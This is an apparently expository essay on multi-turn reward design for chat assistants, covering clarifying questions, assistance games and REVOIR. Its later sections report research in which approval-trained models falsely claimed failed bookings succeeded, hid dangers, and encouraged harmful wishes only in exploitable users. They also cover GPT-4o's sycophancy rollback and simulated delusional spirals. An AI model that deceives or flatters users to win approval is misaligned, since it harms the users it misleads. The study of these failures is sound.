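R is the score for the whole conversation. It adds a measure of how well the final result meets the user's goal to a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, then subtracts a penalty for the number of tokens the user has to read and write. In practice, Wu and colleagues simulated three futures for each reply, looking ahead at most two turns. Liu and colleagues had complained that language models lack a long-term value function, the part of a planning agent that estimates future return. The multiturn-aware reward estimates roughly the same quantity by simulation.

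Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared the result with the same base model prompted to ask questions. They report 18.5 per cent better task performance, which is an average of relative gains. The absolute gains look more modest. Similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of coding problems solved from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent, and the share of mathematics problems solved from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. On the document task, a language model's rating of interactivity rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but a large increase was to be expected because the training reward included a very similar rating.

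To see what the look-ahead contributed, they also trained versions on the document task with the same reward components but no simulated future turns. These did worse than the versions with one, two or three future turns. This is the paper's best evidence that the horizon matters, but the simulated users were instructed to be vague at first, which makes questions more valuable.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the base model, or a model that was only prompted to ask questions. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9 per cent gave the document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3 per cent for the base model. They also spent 10.4 per cent less time than people with the base model and 15.6 per cent less than people with the prompted model. One participant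 complained that the prompted model kept asking the same things "over and over". Someone who used CollabLLM similarly complained of having to repeat information.

These results are encouraging because real people benefited. But none of the three assistants was trained the same way with a single-turn reward, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of extra training on this kind of task.

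The trained model also sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the base model, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

### Adding up rewards over a longer conversation

When rewards can arrive at several points in a conversation, the developer has to decide how to combine them. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in eight environments with simulated users and up to 16 turns. In one, the assistant has to work out what the user is thinking of. In another, it books travel for a user whose preferences it must discover.

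When each turn received only its own reward, training soon collapsed. Most turns receive no reward, including questions that narrow the options and make a later correct guess possible. This is the Portland problem in an actual training run. Qian and colleagues got much better results by scoring the conversation as a whole and giving every turn equal credit.

They then compared two ways to calculate that score. One is the plain sum of the rewards. The other multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

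r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discounted version averaged higher, at 0.565 against 0.508 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.527 against 0.466 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Qian and colleagues say discounting better captures the value of intermediate steps. Judging from the formula, a simpler explanation may be that discounting favours quick success. With γ at 0.9, a reward on turn 10 counts for 39 per cent of the same reward on turn 1. So the assistant needed credit for effects beyond the current turn, but it did best when distant rewards counted for less.

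The trained models left much of their 16-turn allowance unused. On average, even the best one earned its last reward after fewer than seven turns. The main runs began with fine-tuning on conversations generated by GPT-4o, and models that skipped this step stopped improving early, so reinforcement learning seems to have built on conversational skills that the models had already copied.

### Work from 2026

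Qian and colleagues also tested two of their environments with real people, and the assistants did better than with simulated users. But only five people took part, according to M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Their own, larger study took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and trained an assistant to recover them by asking a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description, so questions affected the reward only through that description.

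In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference picture more closely than the untrained one did, while asking fewer questions and taking less time. Training on the final outcome can therefore teach an assistant to ask better questions without making it ask more. Matching a picture is a convenient test because it has a definite target, which someone who wants help with a personal letter may not have.

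In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant for ordinary chat. Language models scored each simulated conversation once, at the end, after at most five user messages. That limit would cover 91 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chat models, so a horizon of five turns may be enough for most everyday use. In a study with 283 people, the trained assistant won either 51 or 58 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version, depending on which simulated user it had trained with. In the 51 per cent case, the longer horizon brought no measurable benefit to real users.

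Several papers from October 2026 address how to credit individual turns in a long episode. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) supplements the score for the whole episode with credit for single turns, which it assigns by comparing outcomes after similar turns in different attempts. Free-text conversations rarely reach the same state twice, so the method groups turns by the assistant's own description of the state. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the simulated user's rating of every reply as the reward. This gives frequent feedback, but it could make the assistant short-sighted again if the simulated user dislikes questions whose benefit comes later. *MIMESIS* (2026) combines task rewards with coaching notes on particular replies, based on the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions. The assistant still writes its replies from the visible conversation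 alone.

*MIMESIS* keeps the simulated user frozen while the assistant trains, as do CollabLLM, UserRL and the experiments by Suh and colleagues, who describe the user as the environment's "transition function". A horizon of several turns lets the simulated user react, but only the assistant learns, so these methods are still single-agent reinforcement learning. They support Liu and colleagues' interest in long-term returns more than their proposal to treat the user as a second player.

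### How far ahead do developers train commercial models?

The experiments with results reported above used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they don't show how many user turns the developers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini train over. Wu and colleagues say that established methods such as RLHF primarily reward immediate, single-turn responses. That fairly describes the published InstructGPT procedure, but it may not describe what every company does now. Zhang and colleagues speculate that leading models rarely ask clarifying questions because they are trained on single-turn preference data.

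The models' behaviour doesn't show how they were trained either. In the test of ambiguous questions about short texts, GPT-4o asked for clarification only 15 per cent of the time. Single-turn training would explain this, but so would fine-tuning on examples in which assistants answered directly. Even training over many turns could produce it if the reward penalised questions heavily. If the penalty for a question in the Portland example were 6 rather than 1, asking would bring a reward of 10 − 6 = 4, no better than booking Oregon at once.

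A long training episode may have only one user turn. For example, a model learning to solve programming problems may write thousands of tokens and run many commands in response to a single request. A developer that says it trains on long tasks may therefore be training without a user who answers questions, objects to a draft or changes their mind halfway through.

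## Helping a user whose intent is hidden

The two-player description is most convincing when both players have the same payoffs. In the Portland example, a wrong booking lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount, so a modeller doesn't have to give the program interests of its own. The game is still difficult because only the user knows which city is right.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In what researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The machine has to infer it from the human's behaviour. The user's policy matters as well as the assistant's. A user who realises that the assistant can't tell which Portland they mean has a reason to write "Portland, Maine". If most people who want Maine do this, the assistant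 can take a bare "Portland" as a sign that the user wants Oregon.

### An assistance game played in messages

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapted the assistance game to language models. The game begins with a random draw of the user's intent, θ. The user knows θ, but the assistant sees only the conversation and the state of the outside world, such as a kitchen or a code base. The two then take turns, starting with the user. A message can be a request, a question, an answer, an attempt to do what the user asked, a correction, or a signal that the conversation is over.

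Both players receive the same reward:

R = G(s, θ) − C(user's move, assistant's move)

G applies only at the end and measures how well the outcome fits the intent. C covers the user's effort in reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong results. The formula has no such term for the assistant because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat computation as negligible next to the user's time.

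They also let the modeller choose who may end the conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' training with simulated answers, the episode stopped once the assistant had answered, so the user couldn't correct a misreading. Here the user can instead accept the assistant's result or send a correction, after which the assistant tries again. This is much closer to how people use chat models, and it can change the best policy (see the Portland numbers below).

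Nguyen-Hien and colleagues work out what the assistant should do by fixing the user's policy, which turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. The user becomes part of the environment again, but still chooses words based on an intent, so the assistant can infer the intent from those words.

Even the one-agent version is too hard to solve exactly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver for large assistance games and applies it to building in Minecraft, where the set of possible moves is fixed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing solvers, including this one, can't handle messages and goals in ordinary language, so they use an approximation that compares asking one question with acting immediately.

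### What a question is worth

The comparison relies on the value of information, an idea that decision theorists developed in the 1960s. M R and colleagues define it for clarifying questions as a difference between two averages:

value of a question = average, over possible answers, of the best expected result after the answer − best expected result now

In the Portland example, this is 10 − 4 = 6, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than 6.

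A popular alternative is to ask whichever question reduces uncertainty the most. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and the right seat is worth 1 extra point. An answer about the seat removes one bit of uncertainty, while an answer about the city removes only 0.88, because the assistant already considers Oregon more likely. A method that maximises information gain would ask about the seat first. But knowing the user's seat preference raises the expected payoff by only 0.5 points, which is less than the points lost by asking.

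Now suppose the user can correct a wrong booking, and that undoing it costs 2. If the assistant books Oregon first, the 70 per cent who want Oregon get 10 and the others end up with 10 − 2 = 8:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4

Booking first scores higher on average than asking, which scores 9. Asking deducts 1 point for every user, while a correction deducts 2 points but only three users in ten need one. Booking first remains better unless a correction deducts more than about 3.3 points.

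The calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake. If only a fraction *n* of the people who want Maine notice that the ticket is for Oregon, and the rest end up with −10, booking first is worth 4 + 5.4*n*. This exceeds 9 only if *n* is above roughly 0.93. So if one in ten of these users misses the airport on the confirmation, the assistant should ask first.

### How REVOIR chooses

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, makes this comparison whenever it's the assistant's turn. It is a program around an existing language model and needs no further training. For a question-answering task, it works as follows:

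1. The language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program scales the scores so that they add up to 1, which gives the belief.
2. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each guess, it also writes the reply that a user with that intent would probably give.
3. The program updates the belief as if that reply had arrived. The model drafts an answer to the original request and scores it against the guesses. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
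4. The model drafts an answer from its current belief too, and the average score of that draft is the value of acting. If the user may send corrections, the program adds the expected benefit of a second attempt.

The assistant asks its best question if asking has a higher value than acting, and otherwise it acts. Like CollabLLM, REVOIR simulates possible futures, but it does so during the conversation rather than in training.

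Several of the numbers are rough. The program estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the likeliest guess. In the Portland case this gives 0.3, which happens to be right. The program also assumes that the assistant will act straight after the reply, so it undervalues any question that is mainly useful for setting up a better second question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method short-sighted.

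The cost function is also somewhat odd. In the question-answering tests, a message has zero cost up to a word limit (100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user in the main runs). The cost then rises, reaching 1 at twice the limit. An assistant can therefore ask ten short questions in a row at zero cost, though many people would leave the conversation before the tenth.

### Tests on ambiguous questions

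CondAmbigQA is a collection of 2,000 questions that each have several reasonable readings. One question is who played Santa in "Miracle on 34th St", which has several film and television versions. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini played a user with one reading in mind and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then chooses an action, in this case asking or answering. "Information gain" is REVOIR with its goal changed to reducing uncertainty.

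| Method | Questions (answer is final) | Correctness | Questions plus corrections (user may correct) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Model told the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

With this model, REVOIR was about as accurate as ReAct but asked for roughly half as much clarification. Its advantage over information gain was small. The highest score with a final answer, 0.564, came from sampling ReAct twenty times and taking a vote, but used about seven times as many tokens as REVOIR did in the table. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions, and REVOIR was more accurate than every version of ReAct when the answer was final.

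REVOIR's behaviour also changed in the direction the corrected-booking calculation predicts. When users could send corrections, it asked 1.0 questions on average instead of 1.9. With looser word limits, even the combined number of questions and corrections fell. ReAct asked 4.5 questions instead of 3.8 when corrections were possible, although its prompt explained that it could commit to an answer sooner and revise it later.

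Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user against nine human annotators, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The annotators' verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but when the simulated user had rejected an answer, they agreed in only 8 of 18. Real people may therefore send fewer corrections than the simulated user, partly because they're easier to please.

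### Making breakfast to someone's taste

The second test, ADAPT, has an assistant prepare breakfast in a text simulation of a kitchen. The simulated user has a hidden list of preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the assistant's score is the share of these preferences it satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the competing methods could ask while cooking.

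With example preference lists in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44 per cent and asked nearly five times as many questions. REVOIR's 59 per cent is less impressive because the user's own list was among the examples, so the table covers only users whose lists were not in the prompt. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

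| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The version without examples is probably the best evidence that explicit reasoning about the user helps. It did nearly as well as the assistant that always asked, with about a tenth of the questions. It also did much better than ReAct, which asked a similar number of questions to this version.

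But this version kept a separate probability for each preference. When REVOIR instead compared complete lists of preferences, and had no examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent, no better than ReAct. Both versions used the same rule for deciding whether to ask or act, so a sound rule helps little if the beliefs it relies on are poor. The assistance game doesn't specify how a language model should represent its beliefs.

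### Evidence from people

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that nobody has tested REVOIR with real users. The closest human evidence is a study by M R and colleagues in which 76 people tried to match a reference picture. The assistant in that study doesn't calculate anything like REVOIR's values during a conversation. Instead, its training takes the value of information into account.

A short piece of algebra connects the two approaches. The value of each question is the best expected result after the answer minus the best expected result before it. If we add these values over a conversation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected result at the end minus the expected result from the request alone. Training can't change the second term much, so rewarding the final result approximately rewards the total value of the questions.

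In simulation, the assistant recovered 78 per cent of the hidden details after this training, up from 28 per cent, while asking the same number of questions. When neither could ask questions, the trained assistant did no better than the untrained one (14 against 15 per cent), so the improvement came from the questions rather than from better guesses.

The human participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. However, the trained assistant's questions were each about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers to them. The whole exchange grew from 195 to 267 words, but the average round was about a minute and a half shorter. Whether C fell for the user depends on whether it is measured in questions, words or minutes.

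The study tested the assistant's choice of questions more than its decision whether to ask, because it kept asking until the participant stopped it. In simulation, the trained assistants could also choose when to stop. They stopped too early, and the share of hidden details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when they had to ask one question per detail.

### A payoff table with a column for the model

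*GTAlign* has the model work through the game in its written reasoning, with separate payoffs for the model and the user. The user can ask a vague or a detailed question. The model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a follow-up question. Before replying, the model writes down both payoffs for each combination of these choices, finds the combination with the highest geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two payoffs), and gives the type of response in that combination.

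The paper's example, where both sides settle for 1 although 3 is available, is a coordination problem rather than the prisoner's dilemma it is supposed to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. Here, the user does better by being vague if the model answers directly (1 against 0), but better by giving detail if the model asks for clarification (2 against 1). The example resembles the worse equilibrium in the Portland game, where the assistant never asks because the user wouldn't give a useful answer. Each player needs to expect the other to cooperate, but neither has to act against its own interest.

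It's also unclear why the model should have a payoff column at all. The researchers define the two sides' "welfare" during training as weighted sums:

- User: 0.5 × answer quality + 0.2 × length score + 0.3 × speed score
- Model: 0.4 × answer quality + 0.2 × length score + 0.4 × game-reasoning score

The weights were chosen before training began. Two fifths of the model's supposed welfare comes from the game-reasoning score, which measures whether the model followed the required format and wrote a good payoff table. That score may be a useful training signal, but it isn't a finding about what benefits a language model.

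During training, the model sometimes gave the user and the assistant identical payoffs for every combination of actions. The researchers discouraged this because they thought it made the optimisation trivial. But identical payoffs define an assistance game, and choosing well in one can still be difficult because the assistant has to find out which action has the high payoff. Equal payoffs were therefore arguably a more sensible description of the model's position than unequal ones.

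The company that runs the model can also set the payoffs. In one demonstration, the researchers stopped the model after it wrote its table, subtracted a charge for tokens from the user's payoffs, and let it continue. The model then answered directly instead of asking a clarifying question, which suited users who pay per token. The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that a provider could use the same method to favour its own profits over the user's interests, but they argue that an explicit table at least makes such a bias easier to audit.

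The training improved the answers. Three annotators rated replies from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.46 for the original 3-billion-parameter model to 3.73 after fine-tuning on examples and 4.15 after the full training. These ratings don't show how much the game contributed, because the annotators didn't rate a model trained with reinforcement learning but without the game.

An automatic comparison is more informative. The researchers trained another version only on the user's welfare, with no reward for game reasoning, and it largely stopped using the payoff-table format. On ambiguous questions, it still scored 0.900 for answer quality, against 0.923 for the full method. The gap was much larger on safety-related requests, where it scored 0.725 against 0.980. So the game framing added little on ambiguous questions, the setting that most resembles the Portland problem, although it may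 have helped elsewhere.

### Do reasoning models already do this?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether more time to reason makes chat models better at deciding when to ask, as it should if they already played the assistance game well. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with the ReAct prompt at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They report similar trends for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute this to the models using the extra tokens to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether more information would help.

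Asking less can be reasonable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the question about Santa with a list of actors from five versions of the story. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, but a short list may be what some users want. An assistant could also list flights to both Portlands in one message. Booking both would waste money, though, so covering every possibility works less well once the assistant acts on the user's behalf.

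A better test is whether the number of questions changes with the stakes. A player in an assistance game would ask less when mistakes are easy to undo and more when they are hard to undo. The ordinary models gave mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite, asking more when users could correct it. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking in that case, as a player would, but it had asked very little to begin with.

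This is one team's result, from small models and simulated users, and larger models may behave differently. For now, the assistance game looks more useful as a standard for designing assistants than as a description of what chat models do. REVOIR had to supply the belief, the costs and the comparison from outside the model. With them, Llama-3.1-8B asked fewer questions than with the ordinary prompt and was about as accurate. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, which had asked very few questions with the ordinary prompt, asked more and answered more accurately. The ordinary prompt therefore seems to have led Llama-3.1-8B to ask too many questions and the other two models to ask too few.

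## When the assistant pleases the user at the user's expense

In an assistance game, whatever helps the user raises the assistant's reward by the same amount. But developers can't measure help directly, so they may reward something easier to collect, such as thumbs-up clicks. People usually approve of what helps them. When they don't, user and assistant are in a mixed-motive game, because the user's return depends on being helped while the assistant's depends on approval.

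Suppose we change the Portland booking so that the airline's system returns an error only the assistant can see. If the assistant reports the error, the user can book elsewhere but may press thumbs down in annoyance. If it says the booking succeeded, the user presses thumbs up, then arrives at the airport without a ticket. Here the assistant has the private information, whereas in the assistance game the user did.

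Let *h* be the share of users who would approve of an honest report, and *d* the share who would discover a false one before rating it. The false report gets more approval whenever 1 − *d* is greater than *h*. If 40 per cent of users would approve of the honest report and 10 per cent would discover the false one, the honest report gets 40 per cent approval and the false one gets 90 per cent.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

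Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on this kind of approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a language model rated its replies as those users might, and the researchers converted the best and worst ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down. The algorithm Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made the approved replies more probable and the others less so. KTO suits this feedback because it learns from single ratings rather than comparisons.

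The conversations lasted one or two turns and came in four kinds.

| Setting | Turns | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage the wish |
| Booking | 2 | No mention of a failed booking | Report false success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | The user takes the risk and has a good experience | Leave out the dangers |
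| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user | Agree with extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved badly, except sometimes when giving advice on risky actions, but harmful replies became common within a few training cycles. In the booking task, the model sometimes claimed that a failed booking had gone through. At other times it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or suggested not taking the trip, for instance because of the weather in New York.

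In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk. Williams and colleagues therefore reran that setting with a mixed population, where as few as 2 per cent of users were exploitable. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice.

Training would find the policy of encouraging only exploitable users to do harm because that policy earns the most reward. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and dislike sound advice, while everyone else dislikes being encouraged to do harm. If a thumbs up scores 1 and a thumbs down scores −1, sound advice for everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouragement for everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the exploitable users and giving everyone else sound advice averages 1, the maximum. The gain over sound advice for everyone is only 0.04,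 but the reward includes no penalty to offset it, and the model could tell the groups apart using background information it received about each user. The result also held when this information didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible.

Targeting makes the problem harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter users) often showed little change after training, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were exploitable. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training examples.

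Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking task it stopped the false reports of success. But the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. This did not help users either, but it still earned their approval, so training reinforced it.

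### How far the result reaches

The feedback in these experiments came from language models whose prompts made them exploitable, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up for advice on risky actions unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues reply that the number could be tiny, given the result at 2 per cent. That is reasonable for therapy-style talk, the only setting in which they tested a mixed population. The booking result depends on the more ordinary fact that anyone can miss an error the software doesn't show.

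The main model was also small. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again saw large increases in harmful behaviour, but this was their own replication, and even 27 billion parameters is small by current standards. Their experiments included no real users, so for human evidence they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about answers to factual and coding questions.

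None of this required long-term planning. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than with horizons of one or two. They expect better algorithms to make manipulation over long horizons more effective, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

When a trained model was asked to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely contained an openly harmful motive. This could be a sign of strategy, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a network produces its answer. A model may also behave in ways that earn approval without having approval as an internal goal, and finding out whether it has that goal requires separate tests.

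### The GPT-4o rollback

About five months later, a similar problem affected real users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

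The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier chats, and didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

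User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. So even a model trained without thumbs data could become more sycophantic if its developer keeps releasing whichever version users prefer.

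OpenAI's account is good evidence that real users' approval can favour a worse assistant. It is weaker evidence for the rest of what Williams and colleagues found, because it does not show the model picking out vulnerable people or steering anyone towards a particular end. In the reported behaviour, the model mostly went along with the user's existing mood or opinion.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with false bookings, because a later rating raises *d*, the share of users who discover the truth before they rate. But a user who never discovers that a belief is false can stay satisfied with the assistant that encouraged it.

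### A feedback loop with no plan

Flattery can do serious harm over many turns even if the assistant has no aim beyond the next reply. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. They started from press reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One was an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, within weeks, that he was trapped in a false universe.

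In the simulation, a user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and the user starts at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with probability 0.6.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each fact points towards the true answer with probability 0.6 and towards the false one with probability 0.4.
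3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever most supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent certain of the false answer.

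At first the user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each reported fact multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). If she voices a worry about vaccines and hears a fact that supports it, her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This makes her more likely to voice the worry again, and another supporting fact raises her belief to 69 per cent. It passes 99 per cent once she has heard twelve more facts for the false answer than for the true one.

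Catastrophic spirals almost never happen with an impartial chatbot, because most of the facts point to the right answer. They were significantly more common at every sycophancy rate above zero, including 0.1, and happened half the time when every reply was sycophantic. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about vaccines, so the user becomes certain of whichever answer the early rounds happen to favour, which is the wrong one half the time.

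Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate than the chatbot that pleased the user. The difference comes from the loop in which the user's opinion influences the reply and the reply strengthens the opinion.

In each turn, the sycophantic chatbot maximises the support that its reply gives to the user's last message. It has no plan to convince her of anything and no preference about what she ends up believing. If she changed her mind tomorrow, it would support the new opinion just as readily. In the two-player description, its horizon is one turn, and the harm comes from a hundred such turns in a row.

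### Truthful chatbots and wary users

Chandra and colleagues tested a possible remedy, a chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose the one that best supported the user. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with sycophancy, and even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 made a significant difference.

In their model, true facts can mislead the user. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the probability that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports her is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40 per cent of the time. If every reply is sycophantic, the next fact is more likely than not to push her further from the truth once she is about 71 per cent sure of the false answer. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to make her that sure.

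Another remedy is to warn the user. She then knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often, so she estimates its sycophancy rate together with the answer to her question. Spirals again became much less common. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, they were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. They declined at higher sycophancy rates because constant agreement is easy to notice.

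Even with both remedies in place, spirals were more common at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above than with an impartial chatbot. For a wary user, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions. If so, stopping a chatbot from making things up might also make its flattery harder for users to notice.

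Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That claim is doubtful for the unwarned user, who treats every reply as fresh and honest evidence and has no other source of information. A stubborn person, or one who asks a doctor, would probably do better. Chandra and colleagues also chose their numbers somewhat arbitrarily, so the simulation shows that a loop can cause spirals but doesn't estimate how common they are.

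### What real conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 chat messages shared by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

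Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, giving the share as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 in another. Their broad definition includes summaries of what the user has just said, which appeared in 36 per cent of messages and are often harmless. But 37.5 per cent of messages credited the user or the user's ideas with grand significance, which is harder to excuse.

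The high rate of agreement fits the simulation, but it doesn't show that the agreement changed anyone's beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion analysis of the same group, examined whether delusional messages from one side helped predict delusional messages from the other. Its statistical model fitted the conversations much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot.

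The table shows the amount by which earlier delusional messages raised the log-odds that the next message would also be delusional (an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds). The half-life is the number of recipient turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half.

| Influence | Average increase in log-odds | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.09 | 2.5 |
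| User on their own later messages | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded fast. The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves this out because its chatbot responds only to the user's last statement. A real chat model also has its own earlier replies in its input and tends to stay consistent with them. The real loop may therefore be harder to break, because the transcript is still full of earlier agreement when the user starts to have doubts.

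This evidence is correlational. A change of topic could make both sides' messages more delusional without either causing the other. The labels are also rough, since most human raters would disagree with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. And all 19 people had been harmed, so we can't tell from the logs how often similar conversations end well. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment designed to produce such episodes would be unethical.

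### Telling a maximiser from a loop

Harm over several turns can come from a policy that training has fitted to users' weaknesses, or from a loop in which each reply only validates the last message. The same developer could produce both, since training on approval is one way to get a chatbot that validates everything. But the two would lead to different behaviour once the model is in use.

A policy fitted to approval should treat people differently according to what earns their approval, as in the therapy-style conversations. It should also sometimes push against what the user says. In the booking task, the model suggested that New York was a bad idea just after the user had asked to go there, whereas a chatbot that only validated would have agreed that the trip was lovely. A loop should instead move people in the direction they already lean. Two users with opposite opinions should drift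 apart, and when a user changes sides halfway through, the chatbot should change sides too.

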